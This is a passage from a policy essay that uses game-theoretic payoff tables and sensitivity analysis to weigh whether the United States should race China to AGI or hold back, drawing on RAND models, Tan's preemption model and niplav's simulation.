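The survey is good evidence against assuming that the danger is mainly Western, but it is poor evidence about g. It asked ordinary people, but a few officials or executives, who would not be a random sample of the population, would control a superintelligence. Values in general differ more within each country than between the two, as robo, another commenter on Tomás B.'s question, observes.

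### A range for the gap

For each part, the table gives one value that implies a small gap and one that implies a large gap. The last column shows the result of moving that part from its low-gap value to its high-gap value while the others stay at their middle values.

| | Small gap | Middle | Large gap | Gap if only this part changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first builder dominates, d | 20% | 50% | 90% | 0.04 to 0.18 |
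| Chance that bad rule becomes permanent, f | 30% | 50% | 90% | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Chance of rule by a small group if China dominates, c_C | 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Chance of rule by a small group if the US dominates, c_U | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Share of value lost under such rule, h | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| **Value gap, g** | **0.01** | **0.09** | **0.67** | |

People on both sides mostly agree that a dominant China would concentrate power in a few hands, and this factor hardly changes the gap. Each of the other four factors can, on its own, move the gap clearly past the illustrative break-even value of 0.10.

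The range of 0.01 to 0.67 is wide because the parts multiply and evidence does little to narrow most of them. A gap near 0.67 requires two factual beliefs, that AGI would give its first owner lasting control of the world and that American institutions would survive having that control. It also requires the moral belief that a future without freedom or moral progress loses most of its value, however comfortable people are. A gap near 0.01 can follow from facts alone, if rivals would catch up before the winner could dominate them or if equally few people would end up holding American power. It can also follow from the moral belief that a prosperous life under a permanent dictatorship is nearly as good as one in a free society.

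## How China's response changes the calculation

The illustrative case assumes that China works at full speed whether the United States races or slows down. Under that assumption, racing scored higher, 0.844 to 0.829. But China might slow down if the United States did, or race only because the United States was racing, so the comparison needs two more numbers.

Suppose restraint means a six-month delay, and China can also delay by six months. If both countries wait, the American lead stays the same and the United States is still 85 percent likely to be first. If only China waits, the United States is about 98 percent likely to be first. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, the formula gives the United States these values:

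| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0.876 | 0.829 |
| **US races** | 0.861 | 0.844 |

Racing is still better if China races, but restraint is better if China holds back, because a country that already expects to come first gains little by racing. The table probably undervalues mutual restraint, since it leaves out any reduction in risk from China's own caution.

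If China decides independently of the United States, the United States should hold back when China is more than 52 percent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 34 percent if China is certain to race whenever the United States does, because the United States then can't gain the advantage of racing while China holds back. The one-sided calculation in effect sets the chance of Chinese restraint to zero.

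Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. They therefore take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this view of the contest, represent it with the following payoffs. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

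| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If China races, it gets 2 by racing instead of 0. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other side does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both restrained.

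In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither hunter wants to wait for the stag while the other chases rabbits.

| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now prefers to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, because in either case neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence.

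The two games differ in whether a country would race against a rival that was holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nearly turn one game into the other by changing two scores. They lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone then ties with mutual restraint, so racing is no longer dominant. They could have lowered the payoff from racing alone further, because a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI. But they intend the scores only to rank the outcomes, so the scores can't show how much danger it takes to change the game.

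### When racing is better whatever the rival does

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a condition for this. In their model, two identical countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

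Suppose China keeps to the normal pace. The United States can expect 0.5A + 0.5B if it does the same and (1 − x)A + xB − c if it accelerates. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating is better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If China accelerates, the United States can expect xA + (1 − x)B − c at the normal pace and 0.5A + 0.5B − c if it accelerates too. The cost is the same in both cases, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. Racing is therefore dominant whenever the inequality holds. When the inequality reverses, both mutual restraint and a mutual race are stable.

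With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The table shows the American payoffs for one cost below this threshold and one above it.

| | Before the cost | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the US races | 8.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both race | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Only China races | 5.8 | 3.8 + 1 = 4.8 | 3.8 |

When the cost is 1, racing alone has a payoff of 7.2, compared with 7 for mutual restraint, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the cost to 2 lowers the payoff from racing alone to 6.2, which makes the game a stag hunt.

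This inequality is the small-risk rule in different notation. The increase in the chance of coming first is 0.5 − x, the value of coming first is A − B, and the harm from the added risks is c. The RAND model adds the case in which the rival is already racing, where the harm disappears from the comparison.

In the model, a country loses its reason to hold back once its rival races, but only because the full expected harm applies as soon as one country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely. Suppose the expected harm is 2 with one racer and 3.5 with two. Joining the race then adds 1.5 in expected harm for a gain of only 1.2, so a country should hold back even if its rival does not. A second hurried project would probably add some danger, unless the first AGI settles the outcome before the second one exists.

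In the model, both countries also have the same beliefs about the cost. If the United States put the cost at 2 and China put it at 1, China would race, and the United States would race in response despite taking the danger more seriously.

### If the alternative is that nobody builds AGI

In the RAND model, even the careful countries eventually build AGI. A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all and gives that outcome a value of zero. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth W, losing to a rival whose system stays under control is worth −W, and a misalignment catastrophe is worth D, a negative number. The chance of catastrophe, q, is the same whichever country builds the system.

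If China does not build, the United States gets zero by holding back and (1 − q)W − q|D| on average by building. The two are equal when q has the value

q* = W / (W + |D|)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, |D| is 9W and the threshold q* is W/(10W), or 10 percent. At that risk, a 90 percent chance of gaining W exactly offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 9W. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

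If the chance of doom is below the threshold, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it they are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if the other did but would still build if the other built. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The threshold is that high only for someone who thinks doom would be less bad than winning would be good.

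How bad it would be to lose to China does not affect q*, because a rival that has stopped cannot win the race. In this model, fear of a Chinese-led future is therefore a reason to build AGI when China is racing, but not when China has stopped.

The weak point in this calculation is N, the value of a future without AGI on a scale where an American-led future is worth 1 and a misalignment catastrophe is worth 0. Winning gains 1 − N and doom loses N, so q* is 1 − N. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, N is 0.9, so a future without AGI would keep 90 percent of the value of an American-led one. Someone who thinks humanity needs AGI to cure aging or settle other planets might put N at 0.4, and should then accept up to a 60 percent risk of catastrophe.

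A commenter on the post raises this objection. The winner might gain the resources of the whole reachable universe, the commenter notes, and individual leaders might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. The objection is weaker against a temporary ban, at least for people who care about later generations, because they would lose little from a 30-year delay if AGI then arrived safely. If the other inputs keep their illustrative values and the chance of war is the same as under restraint, a world in which nobody builds AGI is better than racing when N is above about 0.85.

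When the alternative is no AGI, the whole risk of catastrophe counts against building it, not just the part that racing adds, so the p(doom) surveys are the right estimates to compare with q*. The post cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. That would be enough for a stag hunt if they also thought doom was more than nine times as bad as winning was good.

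### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan wrote in 2025 and revised in May 2026, comes to the opposite conclusion. In its model, making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. Two countries are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. In the letters of the last model, with I as the cost of deployment and S as the share of the prize that goes to the second country, the payoffs are

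First to deploy: (1 − S)(1 − q)W − q|D| − I

Second: S(1 − q)W − q|D|

The expected cost of catastrophe, q|D|, is the same in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both countries. It cancels, and going first is better whenever

W > I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − q))

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, deployment costs 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and the second country gets nothing. Going first beats going second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. If the prize is worth between those amounts, each country rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss is 200, the top rises to 51.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25.

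Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's model, waiting gives no protection. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the model to any number of participants and keeps the same threshold for deployment, so adding competitors does not restore the deterrent.

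Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If a country thinks its AI is 5 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 5. Both countries can believe this at once, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the more eager each will be to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman justify building powerful AI themselves.

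### Will the rival build it anyway?

The models disagree because Tan assumes that somebody always deploys and compares only going first with going second, while the RAND report and the August post also consider what happens if the rival holds back. When the rival is certain to race, the severity of a catastrophe no longer affects the choice in any of the three models. Tan explains the difference from RAND similarly, saying that the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way.

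The two results are the ends of a single scale. Let r be the chance that China builds AGI even if the United States does not, and suppose for now that the American choice does not affect China's. With the payoffs from the August post, building is better when

(1 − q)W > (1 − r)q|D|

American restraint prevents a catastrophe only if China also holds back, so the harm from catastrophe is weighted by 1 − r, the probability that China does. If r is zero, this gives the August post's threshold. If r is 1, the right side is zero and the risk of catastrophe deters nobody, as in Tan's model.

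The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before the United States should hold back, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The last column assumes instead that China is certain to build if the United States does.

| Chance that China builds even if the US does not | Threshold if the US choice does not affect China | Threshold if China always builds when the US does |
|---|---|---|
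| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% |
| 80% | 36% | 31% |
| 90% | 53% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tan's conclusion therefore requires near certainty about what China will do. Even if China were 80 percent likely to build anyway, someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent should want the United States to hold back. For someone who puts the risk at 8 percent, the choice depends on whether China responds to what the United States does. If it does not, the United States should build. If China always builds when the United States does, the United States should hold back as long as China is less than about 44 percent likely to build alone.

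### Why the country behind may refuse

All of these models treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a lead. Each country can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the size of the lead and how bad a catastrophe would be, the result can be a mutual pause, a mutual race, a stag hunt or what the paper calls subversion. In subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

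With the illustrative numbers, this seems to be a real problem for a treaty. If both countries delay by six months, China has a 15 percent chance of being first. If China races while the United States waits, that chance rises to 50 percent. Suppose China's leaders think an American-led future would be worse than a Chinese-led one by the same 0.15, and that a Chinese sprint would add as much risk as an American one. By the small-risk rule, China then gains 0.15 × 0.35, or 0.0525, from its better chance of being first, and loses 0.0324 from the added risk.

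If the United States races, however, a Chinese sprint raises China's chance only from 2 to 15 percent. That is worth 0.0195, less than the cost. With these numbers, China does best by doing the opposite of what the United States does, while the United States does best by matching China. No pair of choices is stable, because one country would always want to switch.

Mutual restraint would become stable if China's value gap were below about 0.09, or if its leaders thought racing added more than 5.25 percentage points of catastrophic risk. The United States could also make second place more attractive. In the RAND example, raising the second country's payoff from 4 to 6 lowers the shared danger needed to make restraint stable from 1.2 to 0.8. In Tan's example where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the second country would need far more, almost 49 percent of the prize, before the incentive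 to rush disappeared. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits does not specify an amount, and the amount could decide whether Beijing accepts.

Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. If so, progress in AI could make an agreement harder to reach by removing that doubt, unless it also made the danger look greater. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, but most of their evidence comes from Western experts and American polls, which are weak guides to opinion in Beijing.

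### Sabotage and preemptive strikes

Countries can also slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other's progress. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both choose sabotage. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

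Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more hopeful about sabotage. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. With the RAND numbers, if sabotage canceled a racer's head start half the time, racing alone would gain 0.6 instead of 1.2, so a smaller shared danger would be enough to keep both countries from trying it.

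That works only if each side knows what would provoke an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because nobody can tell exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. A country might also speed up if it expected to finish before the attack came. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage, like other limits on development, could delay AGI but not prevent it permanently. If projects became secure against cyberattacks, the threat would have to rely on missiles. That danger would then count toward w, the chance of war, and a policy meant to discourage racing could do more harm by raising w than good in other ways.

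### Verification and assurance

In a stag hunt, a country has to decide whether to trust its rival. Let z be the chance that China keeps to the normal pace in the RAND model. Restraint is the better choice for the United States when

z > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

With the earlier numbers and a cost of 2, the United States needs to be more than 60 percent confident (1.2 ÷ 2). If the cost is 6, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A treaty is therefore easier to keep when countries can check on each other and when they agree that racing is very dangerous.

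Inspections also allow a country to respond to cheating. Abraham and colleagues model the race as a series of rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Suppose both countries promise to race permanently if either one cheats, and faster development earns no extra profit in the meantime. A cheater then benefits only if AGI arrives before the other side can respond. If the chance of that is a, their condition for stable restraint simplifies to

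c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The threshold falls from 1.2 to 0.6 if a is 50 percent, and to 0.12 if a is 10 percent. Quick detection lowers a, while an intelligence explosion would raise it, because a cheater might need only a few weeks. Companies also earn money from faster development before AGI arrives, which makes cheating more tempting than the simplified condition implies.

Tan reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Chip monitoring and independent safety audits could reassure the leader while its rival is years from AGI. Near the end of the race, the trailing country might learn from the same information that it was about to lose, and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Verification would then have to come with a share of the benefits large enough to make losing tolerable. So Aschenbrenner's fear that a country could break a treaty and win within months applies most to a treaty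 signed late. A treaty signed early would give each side more time to catch cheating, though leaders who think AGI is far away may see little reason to sign one.

Inspections are hard to arrange even between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Chinese inspectors would presumably also want access to unreleased American models, which would be much harder to grant without helping China copy them.

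### Would China reciprocate?

Some evidence suggests that China's government is not racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the idea that it is racing. They also note that researchers still move between the two countries and that many leading models are open for anyone to download, which would be unlikely in an all-out race. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

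These facts are compatible, because a company can pursue superintelligence while its government concentrates on other things. But for a treaty, r depends on whether Beijing would restrain Alibaba and its competitors, and the absence of a state crash program is only weak evidence that it would. The August post notes that Xi has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but that it is hard for outsiders to know how much such remarks mean.

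Recent diplomacy is somewhat encouraging. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reported that shortly before the meeting, negotiators agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite mistrust and American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

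The governments set up a regular dialogue at the summit, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese announcement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. In both, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

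Neither announcement commits either country to slow down. The incident channel could make war less likely by helping each government tell an accident from an attack, and regular talks could prepare the way for inspections. But both measures require little sacrifice, and a government that intended to race would have good reasons to accept them too. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to China's largest data centers would be much better evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to cheat would have far more to lose by making it.

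## How disagreement over the inputs reverses the verdict

In 2024 the pseudonymous writer niplav published a simulation comparing an AI race between the United States and China with the United States dropping out. Niplav expected dropping out to be better, but racing scored higher, 0.754 to 0.722.

On niplav's scale, extinction is worth 0, and AGI from a single international project with no time pressure is worth 1. The simulation draws each input at random from a range many thousands of times and averages the results. The ranges have these averages:

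| | US wins a race | China wins a race | US drops out, China builds AGI | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Value if there is no catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| **Average value** | **0.855** | **0.640** | **0.7225** | **0.98** |

Niplav gives China a higher chance of catastrophe because its researchers seemed to take alignment less seriously, but a lower chance if there is no race, because they would have more time. The value gap between the first two columns is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 0.16. It is fairly small because niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifetime to avoid living as people do in China, and sees a 35 percent chance that the Americans in charge of AGI would ignore the public and seize power.

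The averages are enough to reproduce the result, so the calculations below use them and do not rerun the simulation. If the United States wins a race with probability p, racing is worth 0.855p + 0.640(1 − p), which equals 0.754 only if p is about 53 percent, a figure niplav does not discuss. Niplav puts China a year behind, but a one-year lead hardly matters because the simulation draws each country's arrival date separately from a range spanning decades.

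One commenter suggested setting China's date a year after the American one, give or take a year. The United States would then win 84 percent of races, and racing would be worth 0.82. Niplav later linked the two dates and reported almost no change in the values, so this link was presumably much looser than the one the commenter suggested.

### How little it takes to reverse the result

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others at niplav's averages.

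| Assumption | Niplav's value | Racing loses if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if the US wins a race | 10% | above 16% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the US drops out | 15% | below 11% |
| Chance that the US is still first without racing | 0% | above 24% |
| Chance that an effort to create an international project succeeds | 0% | above 12% |
| Added chance of war times loss from war | 0% | above 4% |

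Niplav's own beliefs reverse the verdict. The 10 percent in the first row represents a typical reader's view. In the comments, niplav puts the chance of catastrophe at about 60 percent, mostly from races, and at 45 percent without a race. With those figures, racing is worth 0.35 and dropping out 0.47. Another commenter objected that niplav had assumed the conclusion by writing that success at alignment depends little on human effort. Niplav replied that effort does matter in the inputs, since the risk falls from 10 percent in an American-won race to 2 percent in an international project.

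The simulation leaves out war. Including it would reverse the verdict in favor of restraint only if racing made war much more likely and war were very destructive. If the loss from war is 0.21, the high estimate from earlier, racing would have to add 20 percentage points to the chance of war to reverse the verdict. With the middle estimate of 0.03, even a certain war would not reverse it.

For the international project, niplav found that racing still won at a 10 percent chance of success but lost at 20 percent, which fits the break-even value of about 12 percent. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses a similar plan, a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo's team thinks something like it is 5 to 20 percent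 likely, and the break-even value is near the middle of that range.

But Kokotajlo also sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with the deal, far above niplav's 2 percent. Using 15 percent raises the break-even chance of success to 25 percent, which is outside the team's range. That doesn't make Kokotajlo a supporter of racing, because he also thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race. Combining one estimate from a pessimist with the rest from an optimist can therefore be misleading.

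The comparison also assumes that a country must choose between seeking a deal and racing. A commenter who favors an international project pointed out that the United States could seek one first, then race if China refused. If failed talks did no harm, the break-even chance of success would then be zero. If they cut the American chance of winning the race by 10 percentage points, the break-even chance would be about 9 percent.

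### Would China always win if the United States slowed down?

The most damaging criticism came from a commenter who had built a similar model. That model favored restraint, and the commenter "had to really contort the parameter values" to make racing win, but said it was a rough draft and might be unfair to racing. The commenter thought niplav was wrong to assume that China would certainly reach AGI first if the United States did not race, since China might well slow down too. The commenter also suspected that an unhurried China would be safer than a hurried United States. Even if the two were only equally safe, at 10 percent, dropping out would win by 0.765 to 0.754.

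Niplav accepted the first point, and some later work supports it. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which a company that credibly commits to slower and safer development leads its rivals to slow down too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo also expects an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese progress builds on American progress.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when each of two rival companies would keep racing, and notes that the model may also fit countries. As in the earlier games, if the danger is large enough, each company is willing to stop if the other does. But if it takes too long to find out that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, even though both would rather stop. Niplav's assumption is therefore most reasonable if Beijing thinks the danger is small or cannot tell whether the United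 States has slowed down.

Correcting only this assumption would bias the comparison against racing, because the simulation also underestimates how much the United States benefits from its lead. With the seven-month lead estimated earlier, the United States is 89 percent likely to be first if it races and 57 percent likely if it delays for six months. If the delay does nothing for American safety, racing wins by 0.83 to 0.80. If the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe under an American win from 10 to 5 percent, racing's margin shrinks to less than 0.01, and if the chance falls below 4 percent, restraint is better. The two errors largely offset each other, and the remaining disagreement is about how much a delay would improve safety.

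### Three people and their verdicts

Suppose restraint means a six-month delay that China does not match, and the lead is seven months. Under the middle estimates from earlier sections, racing raises the chance of war from 12 to 14 percent and the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 to 13 percent, the loss from war is 0.03, and the value gap is 0.09. Restraint then wins by 0.862 to 0.858.

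The earlier illustrative case favored racing by 0.016. That result differs from the one here mainly because the value gap was 0.15 in that case. The middle estimates' margin of 0.004 is far too small to settle the question, but it makes them a useful starting point because a modest change in some inputs will reverse the result.

Few people who argue about AGI hold the middle view on everything. The next table gives the estimates of three invented people, all within the earlier ranges. Each pair of percentages gives the chance under restraint, then under racing.

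| | Confident racer | Worried about misalignment | Worried about war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 12%, 12% | 12%, 14% | 10%, 20% |
| Loss from war | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Chance of misalignment catastrophe | 5%, 6% | 25%, 33% | 2%, 2.5% |
| Value gap | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the US is first | 57%, 89% | 57%, 89% | 57%, 89% |
| Value of restraint | 0.824 | **0.718** | **0.939** |
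| Value of racing | **0.906** | 0.661 | 0.929 |

The first two people disagree about both misalignment and the value gap. Even if they feel most strongly about China, arguing about it would probably be a waste of time, because their verdicts differ over how dangerous hurried development is. If the racer adopted the other's value gap of 0.09, racing would still win, by 0.928 to 0.910. If the person worried about misalignment adopted the racer's gap of 0.30, restraint would still win, though only by 0.651 to 0.646. But if they exchanged their estimates of misalignment risk, both would change sides.

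Some people would put the added risk much higher than 8 points, especially if restraint means a treaty rather than a short delay. Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent if countries cooperate closely on safety and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a serious effort. A government-backed race need not be that careless. If it were, racing would be worth at most 0.25, and restraint would be better even if it guaranteed a Chinese victory and the value gap were 0.67.

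### The person worried about war

The third person expects AI developers to solve alignment but thinks that racing would double the chance of a war with China and that such a war could easily turn nuclear. With a value gap of 0.05, restraint scores higher, 0.939 to 0.929. With a gap of 0.15 and everything else unchanged, racing scores higher, 0.919 to 0.898. The two options are equal at a gap of 0.08.

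This person could move most of that distance without changing their mind about any facts. The earlier calculation of the gap assumed that permanent rule by a small group destroys 60 percent of the future's value. Lowering that to 30 percent gives a gap of 0.05, and raising it to 90 percent gives 0.14. Two people could therefore agree about Taiwan, nuclear weapons, alignment and Chinese politics, and still reach opposite verdicts because one thinks a comfortable life under a dictatorship is fairly good and the other thinks it is nearly worthless.

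If the gap grows instead because the person comes to expect AGI to bring world dominance, the added chance of war should grow too. If that added chance rose from 10 to 15 percentage points, racing's margin at a gap of 0.15 would fall from 0.021 to 0.011. A larger gap therefore helps the case for racing more when the reason for it is moral than when it is military.

The verdict for restraint also depends on unusually high estimates of both the chance of war and the loss from it. At a gap of 0.05, racing wins if it adds less than about 5 percentage points to the chance of war. The evidence fits an added risk in that range better than a higher one. Racing also wins if the loss from war is below 0.11. Choosing restraint because of the risk of war is therefore coherent, but only under a narrow range of estimates, and that risk more often adds to the case for restraint than justifies it alone.

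### Misalignment risk against the value gap

The next table varies the two inputs that matter most and keeps the others at their middle estimates. Each cell gives racing's margin over restraint in points, where a point is a hundredth of the best future's value. Positive numbers favor racing.

| Added risk of misalignment catastrophe | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.05 | Gap 0.09 | Gap 0.15 | Gap 0.30 | Gap 0.67 |
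|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +0.2 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +4.3 | +8.6 | +19.3 |
| 1 point | −0.8 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +7.6 | +18.4 |
| 3 points | −2.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +1.3 | +5.7 | +16.5 |
| 5 points | −4.7 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −0.6 | +3.8 | +14.7 |
| 10 points | −9.7 | −8.5 | −7.3 | −5.5 | −1.0 | +10.1 |
| **Break-even added risk** | **0.2** | **1.4** | **2.6** | **4.4** | **8.9** | **20.9** |

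Each increase of 0.01 in the value gap justifies accepting about 0.3 points of added misalignment risk. This ratio comes mostly from the 32 points that racing adds to the chance of coming first. If racing added only 16 points, for example because half of China's progress depends on American work, the same increase in the value gap would justify about half as much added risk.

The verdict is stable at the edges of the table. Someone who thinks racing adds 10 points of risk should support restraint unless the gap is above about a third. Someone with a gap of 0.67 should support racing at any added risk in the table. Most of the argument is about the middle, where moving one row or column can reverse the verdict. Dung argues that the risk is higher and the prize is smaller, which together make a stronger case for restraint than either claim alone. A reader can reject one of these claims and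 still support restraint.

The table can also be read in reverse, to find what a policy implies. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might come to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If racing accounted for 10 percentage points of that risk, officials would need a gap of at least a third to justify racing. They would have to believe that a Chinese-led future was about as bad as an American-led one with an extra one-in-three chance of permanent loss of control. Any officials who believe this should have to say so.

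Unlikely possibilities affect the average value gap just as they affect the average added risk. Suppose someone thinks the gap is probably 0.09 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 0.67. The average is then 0.148, which is enough to favor racing if the other inputs stay at their middle estimates. Someone who counts only one of the two unlikely possibilities, that the gap is very large or that haste is very dangerous, has decided the verdict without giving a reason.

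### Which inputs are cruxes?

A government can use the same formula to decide what to find out first. Suppose it accepts the middle estimate for every input but one, and thinks that one is equally likely to have a low, middle or high value. If it learns nothing more, it should choose the policy that does better on average. If it learns the true value before choosing, it will sometimes choose differently, and the information is worth the average improvement that results.

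For the added misalignment risk, the three margins are +2.5, −0.4 and −7.3 points. Their average is negative, so a government that doesn't know which case is true should choose restraint. A government that knew would race in the first case and gain 2.5 points, or about 0.8 points on average over the three. The table ranks the inputs by this average gain.

| Input | Values considered | Racing's margin, in points | Does the range cross break-even? | Worth of knowing |
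|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | 0.01, 0.09, 0.67 | −2.7, −0.4, +16.5 | Yes, at 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Added misalignment risk | 0, 3, 10 points | +2.5, −0.4, −7.3 | Yes, at 2.6 points | 0.8 |
| American lead | 4, 7, 11 months | +0.2, −0.4, −1.7 | Yes, at about 5.5 months | 0.1 |
| Chance that China matches a delay | 0%, 50%, 100% | −0.4, −1.7, −3.0 | No | 0 |
| Added risk of war | −4, +2, +15 points | −0.3, −0.4, −0.7 | No | 0 |
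| Chance of nuclear escalation | 2%, 10%, 30% | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | No | 0 |

The order of the inputs would stay the same even if the ranges changed considerably, because the first two move the margin several times as much as any of the others. The zeros are less robust. A zero means that no value in the input's range would change the choice of someone who holds the middle view on everything else, but different inputs can be decisive for someone who starts with other views. With a value gap of 0.15, for example, racing wins if China ignores an American delay but loses if China is more than 31 percent likely to match it. Learning how China would respond is then worth about 0.4 points.

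The same test shows what would have to change for each of the three people to switch sides, if they kept their other estimates.

| Input | Confident racer would choose restraint if | Person worried about misalignment would race if | Person worried about war would race if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | below 0.03 | above 0.32 | above 0.08 |
| Added misalignment risk | above 9.5 points | below about 2 points | below −0.5 points |
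| American lead | above about 16 months | – | – |
| Chance that China matches a delay | above 89% | – | – |
| Added risk of war | – | – | below about 5 points |
| Chance of nuclear escalation | – | – | below 11% |

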